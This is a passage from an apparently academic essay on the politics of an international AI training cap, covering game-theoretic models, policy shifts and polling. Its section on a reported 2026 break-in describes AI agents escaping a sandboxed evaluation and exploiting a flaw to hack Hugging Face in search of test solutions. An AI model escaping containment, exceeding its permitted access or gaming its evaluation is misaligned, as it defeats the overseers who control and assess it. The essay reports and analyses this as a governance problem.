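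At 2 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 3.1 each, although both would have preferred 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 5 per cent, each state does best by copying its rival. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Moravcsik's reasoning about institutions implies that a treaty needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma but mainly reassurance in a stag hunt.

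Powell noted that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a theory of which outcomes a state prefers also tells you which action it will take. At 2 per cent that is true here, since the state races regardless. At 5 per cent you also need to know what it believes about its rival. The belief has to be quite strong. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is the better choice only when

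q > (5 − 5p) / (1 + 95p)

At 5 per cent, q must exceed 83 per cent, and at 10 per cent it must exceed 43 per cent. Cooperation is therefore possible but fragile just above the 4 per cent threshold, and it requires less trust in the other side as fear rises further.

The belief also has to change among officials in both countries. Suppose American officials think the risk is 5 per cent and Chinese officials think it is 2 per cent. China will race, and if the Americans know this they will race too, because their payoff is 0.25 if they race and −4.5 if they hold back.

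But it would take very little evidence to cross the threshold. Suppose an official starts at 2 per cent and then reads about a serious incident. If she thinks the incident was just over twice as likely in a world where racing ends in disaster as in one where it does not, Bayes's rule takes her estimate past 4 per cent.

### How far the reply works

The reply fully explains the example, because policy changed without any change in goals. It also implies that campaigners might do better to present evidence of danger than to ask officials to care about different things. But after a few quiet years the official's estimate may fall below 4 per cent again, and a treaty that depended on it would lose her support.

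Powell thought the distinction useful but warned that scholars should not push it "too hard", because an outcome in one game can be a policy choice in a larger one. For example, a diplomat may see a training cap as the outcome of the talks, while a president sees it as one way of keeping the country safe. A defender can always find a higher goal that never changed, such as survival, and describe every other change as a change of belief. That makes the reply true but nearly useless, since almost every government wants to survive.

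The payoffs also reflect attitudes that can change without new evidence about danger. Winning alone may be worth 10 partly because officials want to beat an enemy. If they came to see the rival as less of an enemy, winning alone might be worth only 7. Racing alone would then be better than mutual restraint only if the risk were below about 1 per cent, so a state that put the risk at 2 per cent would be in a stag hunt without having changed its estimate. Wendt had this sort of change in mind, and the defenders' reply does not address it.

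Constructivists have a harder time making predictions. Lake and Powell compare the constructivist position to an equation with too many unknowns, such as x + 1 = y, which has endless solutions. If interests, identities and negotiations all shape one another, many outcomes are possible and the theory cannot explain why one of them happened. They also point out that constructivists usually take norms as given when they study real cases, much as their opponents do with preferences.

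Both beliefs and goals changed during the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Delegates disagreed about how much companies should pay to mine metals from the deep seabed. James Sebenius, who worked for the American delegation, describes how a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped them settle the question. Delegates from opposing camps could see how different fees would affect a mine's profits, and some dropped demands that would have stopped anyone from mining, though their goals stayed the same. American goals changed when Reagan became president. He ordered a review, and in 1982 his government voted against a treaty that earlier American governments had spent years negotiating. He objected to the treaty's whole approach to mining, so better forecasts of profits would not have changed his mind. Defenders of fixed preferences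 can call his election the start of a new round, but for the other delegations it was the same negotiation, in which they had already made concessions to his predecessors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, some of the AI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that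 about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

The clearest evidence that the break-in changed anyone's position comes from Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives the break-in as one of two reasons why he now wants the industry to slow down. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also tells other companies to act as if the break-in had happened to them.

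That instruction matters because the evidence supports more than one conclusion. An official who blames careless engineering at OpenAI will think such a break-in about equally likely whether or not racing ends in disaster, so by Bayes's rule she should not change her estimate of the chance of disaster, but someone who blames the way all developers train their models should change it a lot. Which explanation people accept depends partly on whom they trust, so Zaller's work on how leaders shape opinion applies even to a change of opinion that looks like pure learning.

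In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In terms of the example, Trump may think that the risk is low or that the prize is much larger than 10. His words fit both, and Frieden objects to inferring preferences from behaviour for this reason.

The public may have reacted more than the president did. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI with nuclear power, on which people's views have changed sharply after major events. They expect views on AI to change too, partly in response to how the technology develops. But they ran their survey in December 2025, seven months before the break-in, so it cannot show whether the break-in changed people's views.

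### Models that change before legislators vote

Amodei's other reason is speed. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Legislators have not sped up. The Senate approved New START more than eight months after the presidents signed it, even though the treaty covered familiar weapons. If Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is roughly right, senators who took eight months to consider a training cap would be voting on more dangerous systems than the negotiators had discussed.

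The hypothetical training cap of 10^26.5 operations, compared with 10^28 without a deal, shows how much a delay could matter. If the tenfold yearly saving that Ball estimates came entirely from needing less compute, then after two years the cap would allow models as capable as those that needed 10^28.5 operations when the talks began. The treaty would then permit more capable models than anyone had expected without one. Drafters can add revision clauses, but legislators would then be approving a number that somebody else may change.

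Faster progress can also push states towards both restraint and racing, because more capable models can make a disaster more likely but also make winning more attractive. In the race example, suppose the prize doubles from 10 to 20 while mutual restraint still yields 6. Racing alone then beats restraint at any risk below about 12.7 per cent, up from 4 per cent. A government whose estimate of the risk tripled from 4 to 12 per cent could therefore still prefer to race. This may be why warnings and investment have risen together.

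### Developers who changed their advice

The second view predicts that the leading developers will fight a cap, but in 2026 many of their staff asked for something close to one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories in one version, asks the American government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The timing suggests a link, but the statement does not mention the break-in, and gathering so many signatures from rival companies probably took longer than a week. The signatories say competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, which is in effect the prisoner's dilemma.

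They also disagreed about most other things. The Decoder reported that one signatory from Google thought deliberate slowing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, wanted companies to design the tools before the government stepped in. He also hoped the statement would create common knowledge, so that each person who worried about the pace would know that others did too. That could matter a lot in a stag hunt, where people hold back only if they expect others to.

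Amodei went further in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about how dangerous ones would behave, but that they can from current models. If that explains his shift, his goals are the same, but he now sees more value in extra time.

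Karpf (2026) is more suspicious in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that a slower race would suit Anthropic, which is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. From Moravcsik's theory, we would expect a leading company to favor this sort of limit. Zvi Mowshowitz objects on different grounds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic makes others race by racing itself and that its safety standards are still far too low.

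What developers give up is better evidence of a change of heart than what they say. Anthropic has let evaluators in without waiting for its competitors to do the same. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both steps were sacrifices, but much smaller ones than a binding cap would require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wants to keep the controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a plan to slow the race while America is winning it. Romero quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. An American developer's change of heart may therefore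 widen Washington's win-set while narrowing Beijing's.

OpenAI's public proposals have changed direction more than once since 2023. That year, its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an international agency that could inspect the most powerful systems, and a limit on how fast capabilities grow each year. By November 2024, shortly after Trump's election, the company was promoting an alliance to compete with China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner On AI To Take On China*. A year later it raised the possibility of slowing down to study self-improving systems, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. In September 2026 it asked the United States to lead work on international standards, but said that these should not automatically lead to licences or approval before release (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Urges US To Lead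 Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*). These statements mostly suit what the government of the day was likely to welcome, so it is hard to treat them as evidence of what the company wants.

OpenAI returned to the subject of limits on 30 November 2026. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

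OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity is a more precise measure of capability than training compute, and better algorithms would not make a perplexity threshold obsolete, as they do a compute limit. But a rival state would find it harder to check. Inspectors can count chips from outside a company, but they would need access to the model to measure its perplexity, and scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it up consistently.

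OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. Powell and Frieden would call this ranking of outcomes a preference. The company gives up nothing by stating it while it believes it can build superintelligence and keep humans in control.

Such statements have at least reached legislators. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared a November essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned about losing control of AI. Ansari went much further than Wang, calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

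### AI that can persuade voters

Developers may also come to influence opinion through their products. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of about 77,000 British adults, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

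AI persuasion is a bigger problem for the assumption of fixed preferences than an accident is. An accident gives people evidence they can reason from when they choose a new policy, while a persuasive model could give them false evidence or talk them into caring less about a risk they understand. If a company trained its chatbot to argue against a cap, pollsters would record the result as public opinion, and the pivotal senator might respond to it as such. Campaigners for a cap could use the same tools, but they would have to pay the companies they wanted to restrain for access.

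For now, this risk is mostly inferred from experiments. Answering a survey question or giving money after one conversation is different from changing a vote, and in an election each side would be trying to persuade the same people. Foreign governments could also try to persuade voters, and the backlash that Putnam expected against an adversary's pressure can happen only if voters know where the pressure comes from.

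### What governments said, 2023 to 2026

If bargaining changes state interests, official positions should have shifted as governments dealt with one another. The table lists the main positions and what came shortly before each. The last column describes only timing, which does not prove cause.

| Date | Government | Position | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | UK | Existing regulators can handle AI without a new law | No clear trigger |
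| October 2023 | United States | Developers must report training runs above 10^26 operations | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| October 2023 | China | All countries have an equal right to develop AI | Tighter American chip controls |
| November 2023 | All four | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm (Bletchley Declaration) | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | EU | The AI Act will put extra duties on models above 10^25 operations | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
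| July 2024 | UK | The most powerful models need binding rules | Election, new leader |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' meeting |
| January 2025 | United States | The 2023 order is a barrier to American leadership | Election, new leader |
| February 2025 | United States, UK | Neither will sign the Paris summit statement, which China and the EU support | New American leader |
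| July 2025 | United States | America must win the race | New leader |
| July 2025 | China | The world needs an AI cooperation organisation | American plan, three days earlier |
| September 2025 | United States | International bodies should not control AI | New leader |
| November 2025 | EU | Rules for high-risk uses should start later | Complaints from companies |
| September 2026 | UK | No frontier AI bill on the government's list | Delays since early 2025 |
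| September 2026 | United States, China | The two will share warnings of AI incidents | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | United States | Companies should accept outside auditors voluntarily | Break-in, developers' appeals |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI (unwritten) | Leaders' meeting |
| November 2026 | United States | No "globalist regulation" of AI | No clear trigger |

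Elections explain the largest reversals. President Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office. In Britain, a new Labour government promised a law, but The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. An American election had changed British policy even though what British voters wanted had not changed. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) still listed no such bill.

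Organised interests probably explain more of the EU's change. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives asked for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, and in November the Commission proposed a delay. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the proposal is now law and postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on the largest models remain, so the EU changed its timetable more than its aims.

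None of the changes clearly followed public opinion alone. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 worried voters and officials at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each group's concerns influenced the 2023 positions.

The September 2026 steps are the best evidence that incidents have influence. Within three months of the break-in, Trump, who opposed regulation, had agreed to exchange warnings with China and had signed an accord on outside auditors with six technology companies. However, both steps are non-binding. According to VOA, Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His officials had said much the same at the United Nations fourteen months earlier. He seems to have changed his mind about which precautions are worth taking, but not about who should control AI.

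China's position has changed least. In 2023 its government wanted equal rights to develop AI and no technological barriers, and its 2025 proposal for a new organisation had similar aims. China has had the same leader throughout, which fits the view that new leaders change a state's position more than new arguments do. Its position would also have changed little if it depended mainly on American chip controls, because those have stayed in place, with exceptions, under both American presidents. After nearly four years of summits and meetings, neither government has visibly changed what it wants from the other.

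## What publics want, and how firmly

Most people want governments to regulate AI, and most Americans want it to develop more slowly. But a treaty on frontier AI would commit their country to a limit on the understanding that its rival keeps to it too. Pollsters have rarely asked about this more specific commitment, so most of the evidence on public support for a treaty comes from answers to easier questions.

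### An experiment in seven countries

The best comparison across countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who surveyed 14,239 adults online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure each feature's effect.

The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and where the rules would apply (nationally or internationally). Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

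Across the seven countries, a proposal that put safety first was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first. Having governments write the rules and making them international each added 2.9 points. However, the countries differed a great deal.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
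| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |

The figures are in percentage points, and those in brackets are small enough to be due to chance. The United States and China, which a cap on frontier training would need most, are the only two countries whose people did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with trade and environmental politics, where people's views often reflect their country's competitive position.

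The two proposals in a pair shared any given feature about three times in seven, so these effects understate how often people chose the side they leaned towards. If e is the effect in percentage points, then in pairs that differ on a feature, the more popular version wins this percentage of the time:

50 + 7e/8

By this formula, Americans chose safety about 65 per cent of the time and international rules about 50 per cent of the time. Chinese respondents chose national rules about 54 per cent of the time, a fairly mild preference. The estimates imply that Chinese respondents would choose an international safety rule written by governments in 54 per cent of all its comparisons, against 58 per cent for a national version.

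The ratings suggest that few people had strong views. Putting safety first raised a proposal's rating by only 0.22 on the seven-point scale, and making it international raised it by 0.06. Even the least popular combination averaged about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. The proposal on the left won 55.8 per cent of the time, so its position on the screen mattered almost as much as whether it put safety first. The random design stops this from biasing the results, but people with firm opinions would have been harder to sway. About 39 per cent of respondents failed an attention check, and those who passed had slightly clearer preferences.

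None of the proposals mentioned frontier models, a limit on training, the cost of the rules or what a rival would do in return. The closest subject was warfare, where foreign AI can clearly hurt people at home. Making the rules international added 5.0 points for warfare, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. A training cap might get a similar boost if people saw frontier models as a danger from abroad. But even on warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans had no significant preference.

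Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs with people who had none of these. The effect of putting safety first was 8.5 points weaker in the privileged group. Most legislators and negotiators come from that group, so they may want less caution than the public does, even before any company lobbies them.

### What an average can hide

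Americans may care whether rules are national or international even if the average effect is near zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of people choose an international rule whenever they can. The other two thirds mildly prefer national rules, but they choose on safety first and consider whether a rule is national or international only when both proposals have the same purpose.

If researchers vary these two features at random, an international rule is 50 points more likely to win among the internationalists and 25 points less likely among everyone else. The average effect is

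(1/3 × 50) − (2/3 × 25) = 0

Yet national rules would win a referendum on that question alone by two to one. The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik described this problem with conjoint experiments in 2022. The average depends on both how many people hold a preference and how strongly they hold it, whereas the result of a vote depends only on how many.

Opinion on AI rules is probably split roughly by whether people would give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems. Lundgren and Tallberg found a clear preference for international rules among those who would, and almost none among those who would not. The pivotal senator has to satisfy the voters in her state, so it matters to her which group is larger there.

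### American opinion after the break-in

In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

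Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. Earlier that month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described similar results from a Politico poll.

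It is less clear that the break-in at Hugging Face caused this fear. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 per cent said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. That rise came before the break-in, and in September, two months after it, the figure was 53 per cent. This is only a rough test, because people could become more afraid of runaway AI agents without expecting more harm in their own daily lives.

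Americans came to expect more harm from AI even as they used it more. Quinnipiac's release for the March poll (2026) shows that 51 per cent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent a year earlier.

People's fears also affect which kind of agreement they might support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Limits on deployment could address much of the first concern, but a model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous before anyone releases it. The strongest argument for a training cap therefore rests on the concern that fewer people put first.

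### Wanting both safety and a lead

Americans also want their country to stay ahead in AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. About 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security, while 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. These totals mean that at least 59 per cent both wanted the rules and said a US lead was important.

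These answers conflict less than they seem to. People can call any number of things important, but they have to rank two aims when asked to choose between them. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 43 per cent considered the lead extremely or very important and 34 per cent somewhat important. The total, 77 per cent, is close to Gallup's figure. In the Associated Press poll, slightly less than half said that competing with China was extremely or very important. Most Americans therefore care about the lead, but fewer than half care about it a great deal.

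When pollsters make people choose, they choose safety by a wide margin, even if the question names China. The table includes results from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), which reported on Quinnipiac's September poll.

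| Source and date of survey | Cautious option | Faster option |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024, 1,040 Americans | Use the American lead to stop any country building powerful AI: 50% | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain safety and security rules: about 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible: 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
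| International Business Times, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Safety is more important: 81% | Staying at the forefront is more important: 14% |

None of these questions included the premise that American caution would let China pull ahead, so many respondents may have assumed that the United States could have both strict rules and the best models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same combination of views in a mid-September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults. Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

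People who want both could still be consistent. In the race example with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, a state's best outcome is for both sides to hold back, and its worst is to hold back alone. Someone with that ranking would support a cap that China also obeyed and oppose one that bound only American companies.

If 81 per cent of Americans put safety first and 43 per cent consider the lead extremely or very important, then between 24 and 43 per cent hold both views. Their support for a cap would probably depend on China. Another 38 to 57 per cent put safety first but care less about the lead, so they might accept a cap whatever China did. These ranges are only a rough guide because the two figures come from different polls, three months apart.

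Party differences matter because a treaty would need votes from both parties in the Senate. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered leading in AI extremely or very important. So did 56 per cent of people aged 65 or over, who vote at high rates, but only 26 per cent of those under 30.

The public also sees the AI race differently from most American officials. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. In Moravcsik's terms, people who think their country is losing should expect to do worse without an agreement, and so should be more willing to accept a cap, though they might equally want to catch up first.

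### Stop, pause or ban

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. For its report *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute asked voters in June 2026 to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's; 66 per cent chose standards and 21 per cent chose a ban. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated and 47 per cent chose to slow down.

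The figures were probably lower because many people who will accept a pause when nothing milder is on offer prefer standards or a slowdown when they can have one. A change in the public mood is a less likely explanation, because Americans were becoming more worried about AI. A pause also ends once developers show that their systems are safe, while a ban might not. Campaigners cannot fairly treat the two thirds who accepted a pause as supporters of a permanent ban. A cap that developers could exceed after passing safety tests would be closer to what most people chose in all three surveys.

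These polls reflect their sponsors' interests. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates what TIME calls "a more cautious path" in AI development, described mandatory standards as a way to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. The alternative it offered put all the responsibility on users, and respondents chose standards by 78 per cent to 8. Quinnipiac used less dramatic wording and still found 86 per cent in support of independent safety standards and 9 per cent opposed, so the sponsor's wording does not explain why safety standards are popular. Sponsors probably influence results more by what they leave out, such as a milder alternative to a pause.

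They also choose which findings to stress. The AI Policy Institute reported in June that differences between the parties were negligible. In the Associated Press poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown between the two polls, so some Republicans may have followed him, as Zaller's theory predicts. But the polls covered different topics, and Republicans may simply favor safety rules more than a slowdown.

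The polls also show that a clear preference can shrink when people have other things to consider. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, more than chose state governments, Congress or the president individually, but 61 per cent chose one of those three. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, however, Americans chose government rules over company rules only about 52 per cent of the time when the two options they were comparing differed on this. Most people want governments in charge, but this seems to matter little to them once they are also choosing between safety and innovation. Support for an AI treaty in a poll that asked about it directly could shrink in the same way once people had to weigh other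 considerations.

Of these questions, TIME's from 2024 is the closest to one about an international limit, but it described America using its advantage to stop every country from building powerful AI. A treaty would also require America to accept limits and perhaps foreign inspectors. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations came first, ahead of national regulators. Americans may have favoured them because they trust scientists rather than because they want international control.

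### Fear can also favour an arms race

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. This fits the assumption, common among campaigners, that people who fear AI will want less of it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found the opposite for military AI in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026, they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses that differed in whether they were lethal and how much humans controlled them.

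People who thought AI was risky were more likely to support military AI. The researchers had expected the reverse, and suggest that some people see such systems as dangerous but necessary. If so, a voter frightened by powerful AI might want her country to have it before an enemy does. This would be a problem for a training cap, because the same models can serve civilian and military purposes.

However, the strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial. If people come to like AI less, they may become less willing to see the armed forces use it, even as fear of rivals pushes them the other way. The survey shows which attitudes go together, but not how a new scare would change them.

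In all nine countries, the least popular use of AI was lethal force without any human control. American and Chinese leaders have already said that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons and take part in military decisions that use AI. These are among the few limits that publics and governments in both countries seem to agree on, but they would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

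### Opinion in China

The Chinese public looks cautious or relaxed about AI depending on the question. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7, compared with 5.40 in the United States. They also had the most optimistic view of AI's effect on society, and whether a rule put safety or innovation first made little difference to them. They cared most about having governments, rather than companies, write the rule.

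Other surveys have found similar optimism. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. If these surveys are right, a Chinese leader who wanted a training cap would probably face neither a hostile public nor much public demand for one. In the Nash example, when only one side is alarmed, the terms shift against that side. American and Chinese opinion differ in roughly that way, though Chinese leaders may not share their public's optimism.

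Chinese respondents may not always say what they think. In a 2024 article, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 per cent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support was between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments, which conceal individual opinions by asking people only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones.

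AI rules are much less sensitive than the Party, and a conjoint experiment partly hides people's motives because each proposal combines several features. But the strong preference for government rules is the kind of answer cautious respondents would give. The preference for national rules is a little harder to explain as caution, because China's government had proposed an international AI organisation five months before the survey. Respondents may still have taken "international" to mean a threat to Chinese sovereignty, which the government often defends.

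Chinese samples from online panels also leave out many poorer and rural people. In Lundgren and Tallberg's sample, 46 per cent of Chinese respondents were highly educated, a far larger share than in the population. Weighting can correct the proportions, but it can't correct for any differences between less educated people who join online panels and those who don't.

### Whether people would vote on it

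A government can ignore a popular demand if few people vote on it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 poll, 40 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 per cent thought it very urgent. These answers don't show how many of them would vote on the issue.

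Some pollsters ask directly about voting. Demand Progress, a campaign group, polled 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported that 61 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of independents would be less inclined to support a Democrat in Congress who voted to block state AI laws, while about 15 per cent of each group would be more inclined to. These figures almost certainly exaggerate how many people would change their votes, because the question told respondents nothing else about the candidate and disapproving had no consequences for them.

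A minority with stronger views can cancel out a large majority. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of voters favour a training cap and 20 per cent oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 8 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over it, those voters make up 1.6 per cent of the electorate on each side. A politician who followed the majority would gain no votes overall. Support for the nuclear freeze had a similar weakness, since most Americans backed it but Reagan, who opposed it, still won easily in 1984.

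Voters who do care about AI may also not know which party to reward. In the Associated Press poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party was better at dealing with it. That gives a party an opportunity to take up the issue, though exit polls and election results are better evidence than surveys of whether doing so would win votes.

### Whether support survives costs

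Most polls on AI rules mention no downside, and the one that some do mention is a poor test of how firm support is. Quinnipiac asked whether people would support safety standards even if they slowed down AI development. For the 64 per cent who think AI is developing too fast, slower development is a benefit, so their answers cannot show whether they would give up anything they value.

Climate researchers have tested this more carefully. In a 2013 article, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve reported a conjoint experiment on climate agreements in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. The agreements included between 20 and 160 countries and would cost between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of national income, shown to respondents as a monthly sum for an average household. Support was much lower for more expensive agreements. It was higher when more countries joined, when the agreement divided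 the costs by a familiar principle of fairness, and when countries that missed their targets faced a small penalty. Overall support differed between the four countries, but people responded to these features in similar ways.

A training cap might avoid some of this resistance because it would not add a charge to anyone's electricity bill. Instead, people would miss out on future benefits, such as better software or a medicine discovered sooner. But once a treaty came before the Senate, developers would have a strong incentive to publish an estimate of its cost per household. If AI resembles climate policy, support would then fall, though nobody has measured by how much.

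Bechtel and Scheve's results also suggest that a cap would probably be more popular if it covered all the leading AI countries, treated them in a way people thought fair, and penalised violations. Fairness could be hard to define, because China would want room to catch up and Americans might think it fairest to apply the same limit to every country.

### Whether support survives cheating

People might also abandon a treaty if the other side broke it. In 2014 Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied opinion on climate change in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little support for making a country's own restraint depend on whether other countries showed restraint. People did favour punishing polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if the polluters were breaking a treaty.

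In 2019, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that other countries' failures to keep their commitments were unlikely to undermine public support in the United States and China for the Paris climate agreement. This is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty, since those two countries matter most.

But respondents who tolerate cheating on a climate agreement would probably be less tolerant of cheating on an AI agreement. If China burns more coal than it promised, American emission cuts still slow global warming, and the extra coal doesn't give China a weapon. If China secretly trained a model above the agreed cap, American restraint could leave the United States weaker than its rival.

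Support for other kinds of punishment is more likely to carry over to AI, because these punishments do not require the injured country to break the treaty itself. If China exceeded a cap, for example, the United States could cut off its chip supply while keeping American models within the limit. Belfield's proposal to make chip imports depend on safety rules would work similarly. The climate experiments suggest that the public might support such a penalty, at least if the treaty made the obligation clear beforehand.

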